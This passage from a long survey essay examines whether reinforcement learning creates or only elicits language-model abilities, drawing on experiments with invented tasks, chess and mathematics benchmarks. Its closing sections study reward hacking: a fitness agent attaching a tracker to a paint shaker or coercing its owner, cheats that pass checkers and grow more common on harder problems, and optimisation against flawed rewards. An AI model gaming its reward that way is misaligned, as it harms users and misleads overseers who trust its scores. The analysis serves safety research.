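A model that produces complete solutions but fails tests of the individual steps does not fit any of these. It may be using another method or guessing, or the tests may be poor.

Qu tested the scheme with the experiment on five-digit strings, in which all three models had mastered both operations but RL taught only Gemma-3-1B, which already had rare successes, to combine them. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the other two, show how much a few worked combinations change:

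| Training before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

With 100 combined examples, RL greatly increased both reliability and coverage. With 300, coverage had little room to grow, and RL mostly improved reliability. Researchers would conclude that RL amplifies existing skills if they tested only the last model, or that it does nothing if they tested only the second.

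The scheme also explains the grammar experiment. Most of the training problems were short enough to solve with single rules, so the model earned rewards from the start and could discover compound rules as training continued.

Primitive coverage is the weaker of the two measurements. Some of Qu's models learned one operation by itself and saw the other only in 300 examples that combined the two. They used the second operation correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Someone testing only isolated steps would have concluded that the models lacked the skill, yet RL raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show primitive coverage predicting anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

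### Longer training and sudden success

Liu, Diao and colleagues made a prominent claim in their work on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) that longer training can take language models past their base models on less artificial problems. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, long RL runs let the model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) say that the gains appeared on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the base model performed poorly. They add that this kind of evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how RL found a new strategy.

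Sun and colleagues ran their own experiment on one narrow family of programming problems. These were based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a programming language with a new syntax, which they described in the prompt. A typical problem asks for a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain series of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each, and training it using RL with pass/fail rewards made no progress.

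The researchers then gave partial credit based on the share of test cases that a program passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then stopped improving, with hardly any passing every test. From there, the researchers switched to a pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then performance suddenly rose. The final model solved all the test problems.

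| Reward during RL | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail throughout | No progress |
| Partial credit throughout | Early progress, then almost no complete solutions |
| Partial credit, then pass/fail | About 450 flat steps, then near-perfect success |

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress, and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But ordinary reinforcement of a rare success would produce much the same curve. Each step sampled 768 programs, so at a success rate of 0.01% the 450 flat steps would still have produced about 35 successes. In a simple model of RL, successes are reinforced in proportion to how often the policy samples them, and while the success rate $p$ is small it grows as

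$$\frac{dp}{dt}=c\,p^2$$

The time to get from $p_0$ to $p$ is then $(1/p_0-1/p)/c$. A policy that starts at 0.01% spends about 99% of that time below 1%, so the rest of the rise looks abrupt. On this account, the partial credit was essential because it made complete solutions common enough for the pass/fail reward to reinforce them.

The failed run with a pass/fail reward is better evidence of a new capability than the base model's score of zero at 128 attempts. RL sampled many more programs than that test did, but still produced too few successes to learn from until the researchers changed the reward.

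Partial credit does not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, it slightly raised the share of tests passed, but no program passed them all. Training first on easier problems can work when partial credit fails, depending on the kind of problem. Problems about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the harder family, whereas problems of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

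*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a graph-search task that the base model could not solve. Algorithms that encourage varied answers, assign credit to individual steps or reshape the reward all failed. Mixing easier versions of the task into the training data worked with a plain pass/fail reward.

### Curriculum RL on competition mathematics

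*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to ordinary mathematics problems. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs. A stronger model then writes solutions to 10 problems that the weaker model solved only after many attempts and 10 that it did not solve. The researchers fine-tune the weaker model on these solutions, then train it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran three rounds on each of five models.

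Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 were:

| Model | pass@256 before | After plain RLVR | After curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
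| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Cai and colleagues also count individual problems across the five models. Before training, the models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each, and curriculum RL made 226 of these solvable. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others. These totals are approximate. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark scores in the paper imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but Cai and colleagues count 86.

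The gain can't be credited to RL alone, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information, as distillation does. There were only about 60 solutions per model, but in Qu's experiment 100 examples were enough to turn a run that learned nothing into one that learned a great deal. The comparison with plain RLVR changes both the solutions and the choice of problems, so it doesn't separate their effects.

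Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model solved 68.3% of 120 AIME problems within 256 attempts, far above Qwen3-8B's starting score here. The DeepSeek model, which specialises in long reasoning, did worse than Llama. A limit on answer length may have cut these models off before they finished. If so, part of the gain would come from learning to finish within the limit.

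### Whether a new combination is still elicitation

A result counts as elicitation only if the complete solution, and not just each step, was already within the starting policy's reach. Someone who thinks RL only elicits existing abilities can accept most of these results and still argue that the model could already produce every step. But by that definition, training AlphaGo Zero created no new abilities either, because its random starting policy could already play every legal move.

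A better version of the reply is that pretraining had already taught the model a general ability to combine steps, and RL only activated it. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise this objection to the f(g(x)) experiment because its model had read a lot of text in which people chain steps together. If this is right, a little RL should be enough, and the model should then be able to combine any steps it knows.

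Cheng and colleagues' results fit that prediction fairly well, since their model could already combine its skills on some questions and improved after 50 examples. Other results do not fit it. Two of Qu's three models could already perform both operations but did not improve after 150 updates. The grammar model took thousands of steps to learn its compound rules, and Qwen3-4B never learned the fourth circuit simplification, although it could remove every gate involved. These compound skills look like particular procedures that RL builds up, rather than a general ability that it switches on.

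The grammar model may still have produced its first compound rules by accident. A model that occasionally skips a line will sometimes skip it correctly, and RL can reinforce the skips that work. Each compound rule could then be a case of elicitation, while the solutions to the hardest problems, which combine many lines and were never produced by the base model, count as creation under the token limit. The support argument doesn't account for this possibility because it treats every complete answer separately.

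### How far the invented tasks carry over

Invented tasks have a handful of operations, a known way of dividing each problem into steps, and combinations that pretraining cannot have covered. School and competition mathematics has none of these features. Books and websites contain many worked solutions that combine standard techniques, so pretraining often covers the combinations as well as the individual techniques. RL on these problems is more likely to amplify existing skills, which fits what Yue and colleagues found.

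Training on separate skills also seems to transfer poorly in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) uses generated problems to test pairs of skills separately and together. It reports that RL often brought models above 69% on each skill, but that they almost always failed problems requiring both. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that RL on single functions does not teach chaining. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that transfer is easier in the other direction, with training on combined tasks also improving the individual skills. It recommends training on multi-step problems that a program can check.

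Programming was an exception. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and moving containers. On unseen combinations of these features, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can merge two modules, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect two techniques.

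There was little sign that RL produced a different kind of solution in either mathematics or programming. The bouncing-ball model's score stayed near zero on special cases such as perfectly periodic paths, and accuracy in *OMEGA* stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. These models were small and their training runs were short compared with those of large companies, so the failures do not show that RL can't produce such strategies. The successes came from tasks where researchers had made sure that the model knew the steps and could earn its first rewards.

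## How pretraining and the amount of reinforcement learning decide the result

If RL builds new skills out of ones a model already has, its results should depend on how much the model learned before RL and on how long RL runs. Testing this takes many training runs that vary both, which few researchers can afford with large language models. One group has done it with small models that play chess.

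### A language-model pipeline trained on chess

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters in the same stages as a language model, but only on chess notation. Each move is described by four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check), and the vocabulary has 81 tokens. In pretraining, the networks learned to predict the next token in games people played on the website Lichess.

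The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. To build each training example, they sampled continuations of a puzzle from a pretrained network, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out its branches one after another. A verifier such as the chess program Stockfish picked the best continuation as the answer.

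In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles that have one correct move at each turn. GRPO sampled eight attempts per puzzle. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Unlike AlphaZero, these models started from human play and received only one reward per attempt. The main RL experiments covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with different amounts of pretraining for each.

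### How returns to RL depend on pretraining

RL usually brings smaller and smaller gains as a run continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, $C$ is the compute spent on RL and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and $B=1$. It reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$. Ten times as much compute adds about 16 points, bringing it to 56.4%, and another tenfold increase adds about 3, bringing it to 59.6%.

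Khatri and colleagues measured the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, so $A$ is a ceiling on reliability. A model's average pass rate could level off while its coverage was still changing. The ceiling also depends on the model and training recipe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in these experiments, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a much larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

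A short run gives little information about the level at which performance will plateau. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. The paper's fitted curves gave reliable predictions for mathematics up to about twice the compute, but predictions for coding and planning varied more.

Most of the chess runs also ended before levelling off. Shen and colleagues therefore replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then related the line's height and slope to pretraining:

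$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T)=f\big(L(N,T)\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. $L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts human games it has not seen. The first term, $f(L)$, is pass@1 after a reference amount of RL, $C_{\text{ref}}=10^{20}$ operations, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adjusts for using more or less RL than that, and $g$ is the gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

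The fitted formulas for puzzles of intermediate difficulty give these predictions:

| Pretraining loss | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after $10^{20}$ operations of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

The same amount of RL adds almost three times as much to the best-pretrained of these models as to the worst-pretrained. More pretraining also steepens the line. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law, leaving out one model size each time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised $g$ by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while a model ten times as large raised it by 0.4 to 1.4.

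Only the 20-million-parameter model had RL runs that went far enough to estimate a ceiling. Across ten runs with different amounts of pretraining, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher when the pretraining loss was lower. The network and the RL recipe were the same in every run, so pretraining strongly affected how much RL could improve this model, at least in reliability.

To test the law, the researchers predicted each of the 36 runs from the other 35. The typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to about 5 points when they predicted the largest models from the three smaller sizes, so predictions for even larger models should be treated with caution. The straight line also cannot hold indefinitely, because it has no upper limit.

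A small experiment in mathematics showed a similar pattern. The researchers pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters and saved 14 versions, after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They then applied the same fine-tuning and RL to each version. The versions with more pretraining reached higher pass@1 and improved faster during RL. The experiment used only one model size and did not measure coverage.

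### Dividing compute between the two stages

With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining leaves less for RL. Shen and colleagues estimate that each pretraining token takes $6N$ operations and each RL token takes $10N$: $2N$ for the model to generate it, $2N$ for a reference model to score it for the KL penalty, and $6N$ to train on it.

For the 20-million-parameter model, the best-performing splits gave RL 5% of compute at small budgets and 32% at large ones. At small budgets, stopping pretraining early leaves the model too weak to learn much from the extra RL. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller gains, and extra compute eventually helps more when used for RL. The fitted law predicts that the best share also rises with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Performance changes little near the best split, so these percentages are less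 certain than the upward trend.

These shares maximise pass@1. RL also raised pass@16 in the smallest model, sharply at first and then more slowly. In the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining often raised it further than RL did for the same compute. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them would therefore use less of the compute for RL than one who needs the first answer to be right. Sixteen attempts are far fewer than the hundreds in Yue and colleagues' tests, so the flat curves do not rule out changes in how often the models find very rare solutions.

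### Which moves gain probability

A nearly flat pass@16 could mean that RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, or that it made some puzzles easier and others harder. Chess makes it possible to tell these apart, because a position has a short list of legal moves. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of each move by averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning, in a model with 50 million parameters. They then compared the probabilities before and after RL, and highlighted three kinds of change:

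- In ground-truth amplification, the correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
- In tail discovery, the correct move began outside the top three with a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three.
- In wrong-mode amplification, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often raised correct moves that had started with low probability, but it also more often strengthened wrong ones. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves but left the correct one low. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most probable, although another wrong move kept a significant share.

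The researchers also tested whether RL had only raised every probability to the same power, the kind of sharpening that Karan and Du imitated with power sampling. The best single exponent was 1.35, which sharpens the distribution, but applying it to the fine-tuned model closed only 17% of the measured gap between that model's choices and those of the RL-trained model. Most of the change therefore varied from one position to another.

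Tail discovery is weaker evidence of capability creation than it sounds. In a position with 25 legal moves, random choice gives each move a 4% probability, which is already low enough to count as the tail. A move at 4% has about an even chance of appearing within 16 attempts. But if a puzzle needs three correct moves that each start at 4%, the model would solve it only about once in 16,000 attempts, so raising the probability of several of these moves could make a practically unsolvable puzzle solvable.

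RL can strengthen a wrong move even though wrong moves never earn a reward, probably because the model uses the same weights for every puzzle. Updates from other puzzles change its choices even on a puzzle it never solves, and they generally favour moves it already prefers, including wrong ones.

RL also led the models to write out more and better alternative moves, but not to look further ahead. Their longest line stayed roughly the same length, and solutions that required looking more than five moves ahead remained difficult.

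### RL before pretraining is finished

The chess models always had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether that stage affects the outcome. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. At intervals, they trained copies of the unfinished model with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL.

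RL applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on pass@1, although it did not train on worked solutions. Part of the early gain may come from learning the answer format, since RL rewarded correct formatting and the partly pretrained models followed instructions so unreliably that they needed eight worked examples in the prompt. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported scores come from runs that did.

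The two routes differed in coverage. RL applied directly to an unfinished model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then lowered it slightly in the example the researchers present. They conclude that the narrowing often attributed to RL arises only when RL follows SFT. Their explanation is that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so fewer are left to find during RL.

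This would fit the nearly flat pass@16 of the larger chess models. But Yue and colleagues' curves crossed even though their main mathematics models had no SFT stage before RL, which is evidence against it as a general rule. The pretraining data for those base models may have contained so many worked solutions that a separate SFT stage would have made little difference. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, too few to rule out a later crossing.

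Direct RL did worse relative to SFT on the harder MATH problems, and using a larger model did not fix this. A version with 4 billion parameters scored higher before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the small model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL. In the chess law, pretraining data likewise matters more than model size for how fast RL improves a model.

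Supervised examples could also provide coverage that RL did not. When SFT used all of the roughly 23 available solutions to each problem, it beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32. But it lowered the average score on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while Bansal and colleagues found that RL left those scores almost unchanged. Updating the model with the average of an RL step and an SFT step preserved general ability and gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but it lowered pass@1.

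### Problems slightly beyond the model's reach

The choice of RL problems can decide whether coverage grows. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this choice by generating arithmetic word problems that need a known number of operations. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on problems from different ranges. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

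On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. The models could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so RL had almost no room to improve pass@128. On longer problems, RL consistently improved pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the model almost never solved, helped much less.

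These results plausibly explain the conflict between Yue and colleagues' crossing curves and the gains on invented tasks. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble the range that pretraining had covered, and the invented tasks that showed gains resemble the range just beyond it. The comparison is approximate, because nobody can measure how far a competition problem is from everything in a commercial model's pretraining data.

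A second experiment varied what pretraining covered. Problems can share arithmetic but have different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. If the simplest problems in a new setting made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. In a 10-billion-token corpus, 1% would still be about 100 million tokens, enough to contain many examples.

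Before post-training, developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues next-token prediction on a narrower and more useful set of texts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, both on problems of 11 to 14 operations. For new problems of that length, using 20% of the compute for RL and the rest for mid-training gave the best pass@1. For problems of 15 to 20 operations, giving most of the compute to RL worked better. On these harder problems, combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

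The starting policy also matters for agents that act over several steps. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied the same RL recipe to agents for online shopping, simulated household tasks and question answering with search. Some agents had only imitated expert actions, while others had also learned either to predict the results of their own actions or to reflect on their choices. The agents with this extra training always finished RL with higher scores than the imitators, though their lead grew during RL in some cases and shrank in others.

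### A trillion-parameter run

Most of these experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran RL on a base model with 1 trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token, with no SFT before the first RL stage. It compared this model with a 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way. The larger model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one solved 71.7% after 5,200.

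Tang and colleagues measured coverage by tracking pass@1024 during early training. It rose, then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a discovery phase, in which the model finds new ways of reasoning, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it uses them more consistently. If this is right, a researcher who measured coverage only in the second phase would conclude that RL never widens it.

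The early rise may have another explanation. At the start of RL, the model wrote short answers, and its limit was about 4,000 tokens, doubling every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. The model may have become able to solve some problems because it learned to write longer answers, even if it discovered no new method. The plateau is also hard to interpret because coverage cannot exceed 100%. On a benchmark where single attempts succeed 89% of the time, coverage can gain at most another 11 points, so it has to level off whether or not the model could still learn to solve harder problems.

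Tang and colleagues go further and call the pretrained model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound" that RL cannot exceed. Their experiment does not test this, since they did not vary what the base model had learned. The claim is wrong for RL in general, because AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences in Go without seeing a human game. It is more plausible for facts that a model could learn only from text than for mathematical techniques, which a model might build from steps it has already learned, as the grammar model built its compound rules.

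Bansal and colleagues found that a larger model gained no more from RL, which also seems to conflict with the effect of size, but they measured each model's improvement over its score before RL. The figures for the trillion-parameter model are final scores, and some of its lead was probably there before RL began.

### What frontier scores leave open

The same problem arises on a larger scale with the most capable commercial models. Tang and colleagues list AIME 2026 scores of 89.8% to 98.3% for eight models from other developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. All are single-attempt scores for finished models, with no scores for the corresponding base models.

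A finished model's score combines the effects of pretraining, mid-training, supervised examples, RL and the length of its answers. The scores for different versions of Tang and colleagues' own models show how much some of these can matter:

| Version | AIME 2026, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters, after RL | 65.3% |
| 104 billion, trained on an RL-trained model's answers | 78.0% |
| 1 trillion, after the first RL stage | 84.2% |
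| The same, after retraining the base model on its best short answers | 88.1% |
| The same, after a second RL stage | 92.5% |
| Final version, short answers (about 2,400 tokens) | 68.8% |
| Final version, long answers (about 20,800 tokens) | 91.4% |

The last two rows come from one model with different instructions and length limits, so a change in answer length alone can move the score by more than 22 points. Training the smaller model on another model's answers raised its score by 12.7 points more than RL did. If a developer released only the final scores, an outsider could not distinguish these gains from the effect of more RL.

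People can mistake better pretraining for better RL. According to the chess formulas, two models with pretraining losses of 0.55 and 0.50 reach 14% and 24% after identical RL. Someone who saw only the final scores could wrongly credit the ten-point difference to RL.

The amount of compute used for RL also isn't enough to tell whether RL created capabilities or only shifted outputs. The RL stage of the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, yet it greatly changed how the model answered. In the chess experiments, the same RL compute produced a gain of 5 or 14 points, depending on the starting policy. The best shares of compute for RL in those experiments, between 5% and 32%, are also a poor guide to commercial practice. GPT-3's pretraining alone took about 300 times as much compute as the largest budget to which Shen and colleagues applied their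 law, and current models work with far more than 81 tokens and a single correct line of play.

To show that a gain came from RL, a developer would have to publish the model's scores immediately before and after RL, with the same limit on answer length and prompts that suit each version. Reporting scores for both one attempt and many attempts per problem would help distinguish solving more problems from solving the same problems more reliably. Training the same starting model with different amounts of RL would show whether the gains were still growing when training stopped.

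## What stronger optimisation pressure implies for future systems

If AI companies train future language models with more RL and on harder tasks, they will push those models further from their starting policies. How predictable the result is depends on whether RL mainly elicits abilities or creates them. A flawed reward is dangerous either way, because a policy can exploit it with old skills or new ones.

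### If reinforcement learning mainly elicits

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, presents pretraining as the main source of new capabilities in the company's models, and treats prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of the pretrained model. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of RL agents, likewise argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the capabilities of language models come overwhelmingly from pretraining.

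If RL only shifts outputs towards what the base model can already do, a developer can forecast much of what RL will produce before running it. The developer would sample the base model many times on each task, then fine-tune a copy on a few good demonstrations, as Greenblatt and colleagues did to recover hidden skills. If the model still never succeeds at a task, RL should not make it succeed. This method estimates an upper limit rather than the final score, since the RL-trained models in Yue and colleagues' experiments solved far fewer problems with one attempt than their base model did with 256.

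Sampling becomes a poor test as tasks get longer, because a modest gain in accuracy at each step can take a policy from almost never completing a task to completing it often, as with the long additions. A policy that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, and ruling out a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 113,000 failures in a row. Testing each step separately takes far fewer samples, but the tester has to know what the steps are.

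On the elicitation view, RL selects from what the base model would write anyway, so the trained model should behave like some of the people whose text it learned from. Byrnes thinks this justifies some optimism about current chat models. When one acts kindly, he thinks it reasonable to believe that the kindness isn't faked, because the model inherits its tendencies from human behaviour. He adds that models have been misbehaving more as developers use more RL to improve performance.

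Human text also describes fraud and deceit, and a reward can select for those. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warns that alignment methods that draw on pretraining data are not robust to "further optimization pressure". After enough training on very hard objectives, a model that generally thinks in an aligned way may learn to bend those thoughts to reach its goal. He believes recent security incidents involving another developer's model probably included an example, but no controlled experiment supports this interpretation.

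Nobody can yet calculate how much RL it takes to override the habits a model learned from human text. RL supplies few bits of information, but very few could be enough to give a model a disposition to pass the test by any available means.

### If reinforcement learning creates abilities

On this view, tests run before or during training can miss abilities that appear later. In Sun and colleagues' programming experiment, performance stayed flat for a long time before jumping suddenly, and a safety test during the flat period would have found almost nothing. Developers would need to repeat such tests throughout a run and choose the tasks without knowing which strategies the model would find. Human behaviour would also be a weaker guide to how the model will behave. AlphaGo Zero, for example, came to prefer corner sequences that no professional had played.

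David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, expect this kind of learning to dominate. In a 2025 book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by "learning predominantly from experience". Outside games, no rule determines a winner, so they propose rewards based on what instruments and institutions already measure, such as exam results, energy use or heart rate. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would adjust the network, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

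Investors are now funding this idea. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that several leading researchers have left large AI companies to build alternatives to language models. Most of the new companies work on RL or on world models, which learn to predict how an action changes a situation. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, intends to combine the two. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing RL without human data. Transformer also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling up language models will stop working, so the case for these companies rests more on a theory of intelligence than on results.

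One objection is that outcome rewards provide little feedback. In a reply to Sutton, the Dwarkesh Podcast contrasts the roughly one bit that an outcome reward supplies per episode with the far greater amount of information animals get from interacting with the world. The objection applies to pass/fail rewards but not to learning from experience in general, because an agent that also learns to predict what it will see after each action has far more to learn from, even in an episode that ends in failure.

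It is also unclear whether skills from training environments carry over to real work. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says that if AI's impact stays modest until 2036, the most likely reason is that models became extremely good at everything developers put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap between those environments and the real world persisted. He considers this unlikely because he already sees RL generalise in practice. John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, replies that weak judgement in some areas still holds back each new model. Both are reporting their experience, and the published experiments are mixed. Skills that models learned separately through RL combined well in some programming tasks but rarely in mathematics.

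### Too much pressure on a flawed reward

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will probably be RL agents, but he argues that their plan for the reward would fail. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the owner to exercise. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback would identify such errors and correct the reward. That works as long as the user notices the problem and the agent accepts the correction.

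In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that failures of this kind will become a serious problem again once RL replaces imitation as the basis of AI, because reward functions are written in code, not natural language. Current practice is some evidence that this contrast is less sharp. According to Pachocki, developers already use AI models to grade behaviour during RL against written principles. He calls the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on training having covered the right situations.

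RL can cause reward hacking just by reweighting existing behaviour, and harder tasks make this more likely. Suppose a policy solves a problem honestly at rate $p$ and cheats at rate $q$, where $q$ is 1 in 10,000 on every problem, and the checker accepts both. If training removes the failed attempts without changing the relative frequencies of the successful ones, the share of cheats becomes $q/(p+q)$. This share rises on harder problems because $p$ is lower.

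| Honest success rate before training | Share of cheats after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| One in a million | 99% |

The rows differ only in difficulty, with the checker and the policy's initial tendency to cheat held fixed. This is a reason to expect more reward hacking as developers move to problems at the edge of a model's ability, although real models won't cheat at a constant rate.

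Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can push a policy before a flawed reward makes the policy worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then used RL to train policies on a smaller model's scores. During training, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores, which the study treated as the true reward, rose at first and then fell.

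Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}]}$ be the trained policy's distance from its starting policy. For RL, the researchers found that the change in true reward closely follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how soon the flaws take over. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$. It reaches zero, and the true reward its peak, when

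$$\log d=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1$$

At its peak, the true reward is $\beta d$. If $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$, the peak is at $\log d=2$, so $d$ is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55.

| KL divergence | True reward relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.75 |
| 55 | 2.22 (peak) |
| 200 | 1.49 |
| 403 | 0 |
| 600 | −1.46 |

By a divergence of 403, training has undone all the improvement, and beyond that the policy is worse than at the start. A developer who monitored only the flawed score would see steady progress throughout.

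Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak in true reward from a divergence of 55 to 181 and raises it from 2.2 to 3.4. A better reward therefore allows much more optimisation before true reward starts to fall, but it still falls eventually. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty did not give a higher true reward at a given divergence.

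These measurements cover only preference rewards, a simulated human and models with a few billion parameters. The formula can't apply unchanged to a program that checks answers. With a flawless checker, $\beta$ would be zero and the true reward would rise without limit under the formula, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. A reasonable extrapolation is that a flawed checker also has a point beyond which more training does harm, but these curves don't show where that point is.

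### A correct reward and the wrong goal

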